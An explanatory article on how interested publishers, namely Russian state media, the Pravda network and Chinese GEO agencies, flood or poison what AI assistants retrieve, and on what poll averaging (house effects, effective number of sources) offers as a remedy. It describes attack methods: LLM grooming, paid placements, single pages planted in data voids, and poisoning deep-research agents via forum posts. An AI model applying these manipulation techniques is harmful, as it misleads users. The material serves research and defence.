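# How AI systems can combine sources written by interested parties, and what election poll averaging can teach them

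## What goes wrong when interested parties write much of what an AI system reads?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take much of the factual material in their answers from web pages. Some publishers of those pages want readers to believe a particular thing, such as a foreign ministry that wants its border claims to look settled or a manufacturer that wants its product to look like the best in its class. When an assistant combines many pages into one answer, it can pass on the publishers' slant, and how much it passes on depends on how it combines the pages.

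People who average election polls face a similar problem. Some pollsters lean toward one party and some publish far more polls than others, and poll averagers have developed methods to deal with both.

### Two routes into an answer

A publisher's text can reach an AI answer in two ways. Language models "learn from, and now also retrieve from" the open web, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), a study of state-run news in the data that developers use to build models.

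The learning happens mainly in pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model. Developers gather a pretraining corpus, which is text that comes mostly from the web. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. The basic procedure does not link a claim to its publisher. When a statement recurs across thousands of pages, training adjusts the numbers the same way thousands of times, and the model can then reproduce the statement without being able to identify a page it came from.

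In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes the answer from them. Before anyone asks a question, a crawler downloads web pages. The system turns each page or passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and stores the embeddings in an index. When someone asks a question, the system embeds it too and retrieves the passages with the closest embeddings. It may then rerank them, and the top few go into the context window, the text the model receives as input when it writes.

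The AI companies use separate bots to collect pages for training and for search. OpenAI lets website owners set separate permissions for GPTBot, its training bot, and OAI-SearchBot, its search bot, so a site can appear in ChatGPT's search while staying out of the training data. Anthropic runs three bots: one for model development, one for web search and one that fetches pages at a user's request.

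The standard design for RAG does not consider who wrote a page. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes this design as a database, a retriever and a language model, in which the retriever picks the documents most similar to the question and ignores how reliable their publishers are. The baseline system in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also ranks by similarity alone. Commercial assistants do not publish their full ranking rules and may well use signals of site quality too. But wherever similarity dominates, a publisher can get even inaccurate pages into the context window by writing them to closely match the questions people ask.

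### Slant and flooding

A strategic source is a publisher that gains if readers or machines accept a particular claim, and writes to promote it. Governments are the best-documented case. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments now have a stronger incentive to control media in the hope of shaping what models write. Companies, campaigns and advocacy groups can also be strategic sources. What counts as one source is partly a choice. Hwang and colleagues note that it can be as small as a single social media account or as large as a news website. This choice matters because a system that counts web addresses will count a publisher with forty websites as forty sources.

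Slant is a source's consistent lean in one direction on a subject. The crudest way to produce it is to publish false claims, which fact-checkers can look for. Framing is harder to catch, because two sources can both write accurate sentences and still leave their readers with opposite impressions. In coverage of the war in Ukraine, according to Li and colleagues, Russian state media stress who controls territory on the ground, while Ukrainian media stress who holds it under international law.

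Selection works by leaving things out, and it can skew the text available in a whole language. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual language model, reports filtering Russian-language web text with special care because most of it comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses content that contradicts official positions. On the affected topics, the web pages therefore disproportionately carry the state's view, which would look like a broad consensus to a system that counted pages. Checking each page for false statements would not fix this, because it would not recover the missing pages.

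Flooding means publishing so many items that they make up a large share of what an aggregator reads. An aggregator is any person or system that combines sources into one result. State media can flood aggregators because their articles are usually free to read, numerous and available in many languages. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models, and extracted 118 million state media articles from 136 countries. State media supplied only 0.36% of English-language pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Their share was much larger in smaller languages, at 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones.

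The count of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so Li and colleagues separated outlets whose governments control the editorial line from outlets with editorial independence. Within English-language state media, the controlled outlets' share of pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (Those figures apply 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.) The first big jump came in 2016, when the controlled outlets' page count more than doubled. The second came in 2024, when independent outlets began blocking web crawlers and their page counts fell several-fold, while those of the controlled outlets changed far less. A strategic source's share can therefore grow without the source publishing more, because others withdraw.

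A publisher's influence on an answer depends on its share of the pages the system reads for that question. Even one with a tiny fraction of the web can produce most of the pages on an obscure export dispute. Experiments can test whether this kind of flooding has changed real assistants' answers, but the arithmetic of why it could is older and fairly simple.

### Why more pages can make an answer worse

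Combining sources usually helps. If people's judgments are largely unbiased and independent, their combined judgment is on average better than the individual ones. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) treats this as uncontroversial and is mainly about what happens when those two conditions fail, as both do when sources are strategic.

Suppose a question has an answer on a 100-point scale, say the percentage of a region's residents who approve of their government, and the true figure is 50. The figure on any page differs from the truth for two kinds of reason. One is random error: a typo, an old number, a small sample. Random errors point in all directions and tend to cancel. The other is bias, a lean in a fixed direction, and slant is bias that a publisher has a motive for. If every page has the same bias b and its own random error with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of an average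 of n independent pages is

b² + s²/n

More pages shrink the second term toward zero. They do nothing to the first.

Now let 5 unbiased pages compete with 20 pages that a strategic source has slanted upward by 10 points. Random errors aside, the average is (5 × 50 + 20 × 60) / 25 = 58, which is 8 points too high. Say the random error on each page has a standard deviation of 5 points. An analyst who took all the pages for independent and unbiased would then work out a margin of error from their spread, with these results as the slanted pages pile up:

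| Unbiased pages | Slanted pages | Average is too high by | Apparent 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 points | ±4.4 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 points | ±2.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 9.5 points | ±1.0 |
| 5 | 500 | 9.9 points | ±0.4 |

Further down the table, the average is less accurate but looks more certain, so the analyst has less reason to suspect a problem. The margin of error includes the true value only in the row with no slanted pages. A language model doesn't literally compute a mean, but the same problem can occur in any procedure where each page moves the result somewhat toward its own figure and agreement among pages counts as confirmation.

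This has happened with real data and no propagandist involved. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures for the share of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. The largest survey recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with margins of error too small to see on a graph. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. The smallest, an Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, was recruited more carefully. Its estimate was 4.2 points off, and its margins of error covered the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

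Bradley and colleagues break such an error exactly into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of people who answered, σ the spread of the true values, and ρ the correlation between having a certain value and ending up in the data, in this case between being vaccinated and answering the survey. With roughly 255 million adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 32, and σ is about 0.5 when half the population has had a dose, so a correlation of only 0.01 produces an error of 16 points. By this calculation, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people in April 2021. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, had found that survey data on the 2016 US presidential vote were equivalent to about 400 random respondents, a loss of 99.98%, and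 warned that having more data of this kind makes us surer to fool ourselves.

Nobody at Facebook was trying to inflate the vaccination figures, but a strategic source tries to create this link between what a page claims and whether the page exists. The source can keep publishing until the link is strong enough.

### The effective number of sources

Statisticians have a compact way to express how much a pile of similar sources is worth. Take n sources whose errors all have the same variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The derivation takes a few lines, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives it for repeated answers from a language model. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², which add up to n·s²·[1 + (n − 1)r]. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. Independent sources would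 have given s²/n, so the correlated set does the work of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of sources. With r = 0 it equals n, and with r = 1 it equals one. Twenty pages with r = 0.9 are worth 20/18.1, or about 1.1.

Adding pages barely helps, because the effective number of independent pages can never exceed 1/r, a limit that *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) also derives. At r = 0.5, a million pages count for less than two independent ones. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the same limit in terms of error. As more experts join, the part of the error specific to each expert shrinks, but the part due to correlation remains. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown that the upper limits on what dependent sources can contribute "tend to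 be remarkably low".

A shared slant acts as correlated error when the reader doesn't know its direction. Suppose a reader knows that the 20 slanted pages lean the same way, typically by about 10 points, but not which way. The shared part of their error has a variance of 10² = 100 and each page's own part has a variance of 5² = 25. The correlation between any two pages' errors is therefore r = 100/125 = 0.8, and the 20 pages carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. If the reader counts the whole bloc as a single page beside the 5 unbiased ones, the average is 1.7 points too high instead of 8. Weighting by precision gives the bloc about 5% of the weight and reduces the error to about half a point.

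All of that depends on knowing which pages belong to the bloc. The formula can't identify them, and a publisher that wants to be counted 20 times will try to look like 20 publishers. The formula also describes averages, but some answers can't be averaged. If a system picks whichever answer most pages give, dependent pages can decide the result once they form a majority, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* points out for groups that vote. For example, 13 copies of one claim among 25 pages are enough, whatever their effective number.

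### Why polls are a useful comparison

A poll average combines measurements of one quantity from many pollsters, some of whom have an interest in the result. The pollsters' errors are far from independent. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 US state-level races with the actual results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the pollsters' stated margins implied. On average, about 2 points of error were common to all the polls in a race, probably in part because pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote. Rough arithmetic on those two figures gives an r between 0.3 and 0.5, so however many polls a race has, they are worth perhaps two or three independent ones. Shared error was still present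 in 2026, when preelection polls got the direction of the November vote right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage (Pew Research Center, *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*, 2026).

Something like flooding has happened in polling too. A New York Times review of the 2022 midterms, which the Election Law Blog quotes, concluded that "an onrush of partisan polls" in key states overwhelmed the findings of traditional nonpartisan pollsters, who had largely been accurate but had conducted fewer polls than before.

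In *How Our Polling Averages Work*, plusminus4 explains that a polling average can shift merely because certain pollsters were more active in a given week. To account for this, plusminus4 adjusts for each pollster's house effect, which is its consistent difference from other pollsters measuring the same thing at the same time. In *Explore the 2026 House Map*, Phillips corrects for each pollster's past bias, and gives more weight to pollsters with a good track record and less to polls that campaigns commission for themselves.

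Interested sources differ from pollsters in ways that weaken the comparison. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that, over many elections, polling errors favoured neither party on average, which they attribute to pollsters' strong motive to notice and correct a lean. A ministry or a manufacturer has the opposite motive. Different pollsters also ask the public nearly the same question and report a number with a date and a sample size. A web page may make thirty claims, answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, and be slanted by what it omits.

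An anchor is an outside measure of the truth that fixes where zero slant lies. Pollsters get one on election night, and the Facebook survey had official vaccination counts. Without those counts, the survey's 250,000 weekly responses would have looked like the best evidence available. For most of what people ask an AI assistant, no such measure ever arrives. Which of the poll averagers' methods still work on text, without an election result to check them against?

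## Does publishing in volume change what AI assistants say?

The best-known attempt to flood AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, the sites publish only material copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and warned that it seemed to target chatbots more than human readers. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. Its users hope that language models will pick up the claims in training or find them when searching the web.

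In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in the other 18.2%. NewsGuard's report, which the AI Incident Database has archived, concluded that the 3.6 million articles were now incorporated in what Western AI systems write. The audit couldn't show this, because it measured how often chatbots repeated certain claims, and a single article might have been enough to make them do so.

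### Grooming or data voids?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, with four runs in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, and only four of these used the links to support the claim. About a third of the other 30 could still mislead readers, because they presented the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports".

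None of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda came from the three prompts about claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Five prompts from NewsGuard's report produced 14 of them. The other 20 came from five prompts that repeated details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are questions on which so little reliable material exists that whatever someone has published dominates the search results. They argue that if the network had worked by sheer volume, its sites should have turned up in answers to all kinds of prompts.

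This is decent evidence that 3.6 million articles didn't shift what chatbots say about the war in general, but it rests on only three prompts about well-covered claims. It also doesn't separate grooming from data voids as cleanly as the paper's title suggests. When a propagandist invents an event, nobody else has written about it, so the false claim also creates a data void. An article in Lawfare describes how the two work together when a story saturates fringe outlets and AI systems that summarize those outlets then reinforce it.

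Timing matters for the same reason. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that people who repeat an audit weeks later will get different results because debunks have appeared since. NewsGuard offers this as a defence of its higher numbers, but it also supports the view that chatbots repeat such claims because few sources contradict them.

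### How the questions set the result

Audits of Russian propaganda in chatbots have produced almost any number one might want. Three from 2026 show the range.

The widest test is in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). They built a system that writes questions automatically, some from Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news reports on Ukraine. It put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. The British think tank Demos took 50 claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group that the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and that the EU and the US have sanctioned. Demos asked five models about the claims in English, German and French, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки*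 (2026) puts the number of answers at 3,000. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, most of them on obscure claims | 5% of answers supported the claim |
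| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news on Ukraine | Under 10% aligned with a Kremlin narrative |
| Demos | 50 lurid claims from one sanctioned outlet | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as part of a legitimate debate |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims that the Pravda network had spread | 33.5% repeated the claim |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |

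The choice of topic explains much of the spread. GDI sought out the hardest cases. Greene and Shapiro found that the rate, already below 10%, fell further when they left out the questions drawn from propaganda and asked only ordinary ones about Ukraine.

Chatbots' answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. In a 2024 audit, NewsGuard tested each false claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign actor" prompt meant to make the chatbot write disinformation. An average over all three combines results for people checking a rumour with results for people trying to manufacture one. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, a 2025 report on four chatbots, gives separate rates for different kinds of prompt. Sources attributed to the Kremlin appeared in almost a quarter of answers to prompts designed to elicit pro-Russian views, and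 in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones.

The results also depend on how answers are scored. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts that as repeating the claim. Counting only answers that presented a claim as true lowers the rates from about 70% to roughly 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's 2025 audit similarly confused chatbots that repeated a claim with chatbots that flagged it as disinformation. Failure rates can also include refusals. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China falsehoods, against 24% for Western ones. The gap exists mainly because the Chinese chatbots often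 declined to answer, which is not evidence about the effect of flooding.

The results of small audits also depend heavily on chance. GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary users meet propaganda, because that depends on how often they ask such questions, and only the AI companies have the logs. Several of the models Demos tested were also old, which weakens its figures. OpenAI replied that the OpenAI model Demos used had been retired and had never been the public ChatGPT. The scoring rules differ, so the results may not be comparable, but taken together they suggest to me that the rate is low on questions about the war that many outlets cover and high on claims that only propagandists have written about.

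### Chatbots against search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot usually search the web, where propaganda also appears in the results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran on six chatbots with web access. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One of the 30 questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

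On average the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It wrongly credited the report to the magazine *Le Point* and did not mention any doubt about the story until the sixth paragraph.

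NPR used a looser test to compare chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures to challenge a false story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links themselves, but they varied widely by product. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

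The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came less from finding better pages than from how the models used the pages they found. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first objection is fair for estimating everyday exposure, but it matters less for comparing products that all got the same questions.

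### Paid placement on a large scale

Companies have more ordinary reasons to publish in volume. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants retrieve, cite or recommend it. Agencies sell it as a service, much as they sell search engine optimization. Some agencies in China publish promotional articles through accounts that pose as news outlets or experts. *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such operation from its accounts to the answers of nine assistants.

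They started by paying an agency to publish two articles about a company they had made up, which gave them two accounts that certainly carried paid material. They collected the names of other clients from those accounts and searched three Chinese publishing platforms for more accounts that wrote about the same clients. They kept accounts that seemed coordinated because they promoted several clients, shared titles with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Repeating this process led them to 3,755 accounts. They analysed 1,985 of these, which had published 466,357 apparent paid placements.

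The word "apparent" is needed because only the two purchased articles are known to be paid for. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title, and software inferred the rest from the wording of titles and the history of accounts. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 sampled articles. The account rule accepted 60 of 65 accounts that an annotator considered part of the network, but it also accepted five of the seven that the annotator considered ordinary. Seven is too few to estimate how many ordinary accounts ended up in the total.

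The accounts have almost no human audience. On Bilibili, where the researchers have the fullest records, the median account had nine followers. Their content has changed to suit machines. Ranked lists, such as "top ten liver tablets", rose from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were beginning to search the web.

To find out how much of this reached users, Tang and colleagues asked the nine assistants to recommend products and services in nine categories that the network's clients sell in. The assistants cited 1,580 distinct pages that the researchers could retrieve. How many came from the network depends on what one counts:

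- **Strict (4.5%):** one of the network's known accounts wrote the page.
- **Extended (7.2%):** this adds pages whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account. It catches copies on other websites.
- **Broad (20%):** this adds every page that names the client at all.

The strict count is a lower bound because it misses copies and undiscovered accounts, and the broad count is an upper bound because it includes genuine reviews and news reports, so quoting "20%" alone would be misleading. For ChatGPT, which the researchers accessed through an older model, the strict and extended counts were both zero. The broad count was 16%, consisting entirely of pages that merely mentioned a client of the network. For Wenxin, the assistant of the search company Baidu, the strict count was 18%.

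Tang and colleagues then took 14 other clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's category, three times each. The clients are little-known brands, yet the answers named them in 52% of cases, compared with 68% for the category's leading brand. This is an association and can't show that the placements had an effect, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the same brands without them. Some clients also have genuine coverage, and the researchers based the questions on the titles of the clients' own articles. With only 14 questions, the 16-point gap between clients and leaders could also be chance.

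A proper test would compare the same brand before and after a campaign, or randomly choose which brands get one. The closest thing so far is a demonstration on Chinese state television in March 2026. Within days, a GEO service got major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best in its category. Genuine coverage can't explain that result, because the product had none, but the programme had an incentive to show a case that worked.

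Some of the network's claims also reappear in recognizable form in AI assistants' answers. One client, a bicycle brand, had 1,185 placements from 188 accounts. Many of them described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers about road bikes. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

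The television broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, and the network's output changed afterwards. Ranking titles fell from 50% of Bilibili placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 new placements took other forms, mostly "corrections" that warned readers about misleading rankings or AI answers before giving the brand's supposedly real standing. A regulator issued a bulletin against GEO marketing at about the same time. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was evading detection or its clients had started buying something else. In either case, a filter trained to spot ranked lists would have missed most of the new articles.

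Accounts in the network still coordinated, sharing templates and copying each other's articles across platforms, often within an hour. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that assistants treat pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence, which applies the effective-number-of-sources argument.

### What one page can do

Unlike the studies discussed so far, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, controlled what was on the web. They invented 56 harmless false claims, for instance that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and checked that nothing about them existed online. They then published one page for each claim and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it in neutral, excited and skeptical tones.

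Of the 504 answers, 31% used, cited or listed the planted page. Nearly all of these both drew on the page and linked to it. Guerra and colleagues count any such appearance as a success for the attacker, even when the answer cites the page in order to doubt it, so the 31% isn't a rate of deception. Still, only 26.8% of the 149 answers that cited or used the page carried a warning or expressed doubt. Skeptical questions made warnings more likely, raising the share to just over half for ChatGPT, but had no clear effect on whether the page appeared.

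Where the researchers put a page made the largest difference. Pages on a long-established website appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that search engines had been asked to index appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites left for search engines to discover never appeared. Page features recommended in earlier GEO research, such as statistics and summaries, had no detectable effect, and Guerra and colleagues could rule out an effect large enough to double the odds. Claims attached to recent news did best. Conspiracy theories did worst, possibly because loaded questions lead to more cautious answers.

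### Volume, scarcity and placement

Tang and colleagues found no relation between how many articles a client bought and how many answers it appeared in, either among their 14 clients or in a separate test of 40 clients chosen to range from light to heavy publishers. Both samples are small, and the second test had no repeated runs, so they could have missed a modest effect. One possible reason is that an assistant reads a limited number of pages per question. Once a client's articles are competing for those places, another thousand mostly compete with each other. Volume can still help by raising the odds that one article appears somewhere useful. It can also fill many of the places, as when the brand or its royal hierarchy appeared in the titles of 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's road-bike answers.

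The evidence that a scarcity of competing sources matters is stronger, though most of it is indirect. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. Tang and colleagues tested a case where competing information did exist. When they asked whether a stock-advice firm in the network was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty, despite the network's articles defending the firm. No experiment has yet planted the same claim with and without competing material. Guerra and colleagues worked only in data voids, and point out that switching to a well-covered topic would change too much else at the same time.

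Sources can also be scarce because an assistant can't access them. Some sites block crawlers, which also affects training data. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that much of the news from democratic countries is behind paywalls. An assistant may therefore find almost nothing on a subject that has been thoroughly reported.

Placement has the best experimental support, since it decides whether an assistant reads a page at all. The GEO network shows the same pattern as the planted pages. Assistants cited 13 of the 62 Baijiahao accounts that had promoted the clients in the first set of questions, but only 4 of the 391 such accounts on Bilibili. Baidu owns Baijiahao, and its own assistant accounts for much of that. An article on such a platform benefits from the platform's standing even though no editor has looked at the article.

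Forums and wikis offer the same advantage to anyone with an account. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a long report. Across 176 questions in 11 topic groups, the same few Reddit threads and videos kept appearing for differently worded questions, so the extra searching diluted them less than one might expect. To simulate an attack without changing the live web, the researchers added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the text that three open-source agents received from one such page. The agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs. One of them, Co-STORM, named the invented product or business in 31% of its reports, or about half of those in which it had retrieved the page.

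The topic mattered here as well. Once an agent had retrieved the page, a fake roadside assistance company appeared in most reports, while a fake cryptocurrency appeared in few or none. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. Exposure also differs between products. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's deep-research reports and 0.4% in OpenAI's. Excluding such pages stopped the simulated attack but made the reports worse. After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities told the researchers that they had changed their moderation in response to real attempts to manipulate AI answers through posts there.

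Trusted platforms also link to the Pravda network's sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents such links in Wikipedia articles. A few of them may help the network more than another million pages on its own domains, and a system that only looks for publishers with suspiciously high output would miss them.

Blocking known propaganda sites can keep them out of search results, but it doesn't add good pages where those are scarce. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But 10 answers agreed with the false or contested claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything.

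## How do poll averages handle pollsters that lean one way?

Most poll averagers keep using polls from a pollster that leans one way, but they estimate how far it leans and subtract that amount from its results. If a pollster always puts one candidate three points too high, its results still move when opinion moves, so they are useful to anyone who knows the size of the error. Measuring the lean is hard when nobody knows the true level of support.

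### The standard model

Jackman (2005), in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, worked out a model that many later averages resemble, using polls from five companies before Australia's 2004 federal election. It treats each published result as a sum of three parts:

poll result = true opinion on that day + house effect of the pollster + sampling error

Sampling error is the luck of who happened to be in the sample, and its typical size follows from the number of respondents. The house effect is the same in all of a pollster's polls, because companies tend to stick to one set of procedures. They interview by phone, face to face or online, word their questions in a certain way, and weight their samples by certain rules to make them resemble the population. True opinion can change, but Jackman assumes that it usually changes slowly, so each day's level equals the previous day's plus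 a small random step. Statisticians call this a random walk. If pollster j carries out poll i on day t, the model is

y_i = α_t + δ_j + e_i, where e_i has mean 0 and variance σ_i²

α_t = α_(t−1) + u_t, where u_t has mean 0 and variance ω²

Here y_i is the published result, α_t is true opinion, δ_j is the house effect, e_i is the sampling error and u_t is the day's change in true opinion.

Jackman had 66 polls to estimate 120 unknowns: 114 daily levels of opinion, five house effects and ω, the typical size of a daily step. The estimation still works because the random walk assumes that opinion on one day is close to opinion the day before, so polls from nearby days help estimate a day without any. The average reacts faster to new polls when ω is larger, because a sudden jump in one poll is less likely to be noise when opinion is volatile.

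The model can separate house effects from changes in opinion because several pollsters measure the same weeks. If one company's numbers are lower than the others' in July, August and September, a change in opinion can't explain the gap. Differences between companies accounted for 41% of the variation in the 2004 results.

Later averages adjust for more factors. The newsletter Strength In Numbers, for example, also accounts for how a pollster reached people and whether it interviewed all adults or only likely voters. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* describes how Silver Bulletin, the forecaster Nate Silver's site, reaches a similar result. The site draws a trend line through the polls, measures each pollster's distance from the line, corrects the polls by those distances, and repeats the process with a new line.

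Treating a pollster's house effect as fixed is an assumption that can fail when the pollster changes its methods. *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) handles one such case by letting a company's house effect change from the date it began including an online sample. This works when the company announces the change, but an unannounced change can look like a shift in opinion, at least until enough other polls contradict it.

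### Pollsters with only a few polls

If a new pollster's first poll is 4 points above the average, it may have a large house effect or it may just have drawn an unusual sample. Averagers handle this with partial pooling, which moves each pollster's estimated effect part of the way toward the average for all pollsters, usually zero. The estimate is the pollster's average deviation multiplied by

n·t² / (n·t² + s²)

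Here n is the number of polls the pollster has published, t is the typical spread of house effects across pollsters, and s is the noise of a single poll. The formula is a precision-weighted average of two estimates of the pollster's house effect. The first is the observed deviation in its own polls, with variance s²/n. The second is zero, based on what is known about pollsters in general, with variance t². Weighting each estimate by one over its variance gives the fraction above.

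Suppose house effects have a spread of 2 points, a single poll has noise of 3 points, and a pollster's results have averaged 4 points above everyone else's:

| Polls published | Share of the deviation treated as house effect | Estimated house effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 69% | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 90% | 3.6 points |

Silver Bulletin uses this kind of discount, so it removes almost all of the measured lean of a company that polls constantly, but much less of the lean of a company with only a handful of polls. A new pollster with a strong lean therefore goes mostly uncorrected at first.

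### Three pollsters and no election

Suppose three pollsters measure support for a candidate in a month when opinion doesn't change. Pollsters A and B each publish one poll, with the candidate at 44%. Pollster C's polls always have the candidate at 50%. If C publishes one poll, the raw average is (44 + 44 + 50)/3 = 46. If C publishes three, it is (44 + 44 + 150)/5 = 47.6. The candidate appears to have gained 1.6 points only because C published more polls.

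One solution is to estimate a house effect for each pollster and force the effects to average zero across pollsters. A and B then get −2 and C gets +4, and every corrected poll is 46 however many polls C publishes. Partial pooling doesn't remove the whole swing, because it leaves open the possibility that C's first few results were luck. With the same spread and noise as before, the averages are:

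| Polls by C | Raw average | Effects forced to average zero | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 |

Partial pooling does limit how far C can move the average. Polls from one company share its house effect, so their errors are correlated, here with r = 4/13. By the formula for the effective number of sources, C's polls together can never count for more than 13/4, or 3.25, separate polls. The average stays below 47.8 even if C publishes a thousand polls, whereas the raw average would approach 50.

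The corrected average of 46 could still be wrong. It is 2 points too high if A and B are right and the true figure is 44, or 4 points too low if C is right and the true figure is 50. House effects of 0, 0 and +6, or −6, −6 and 0, explain the polls exactly as well as −2, −2 and +4. More polls from the same companies can't show which set is correct, because adding a constant to true opinion on every day and subtracting it from every house effect leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

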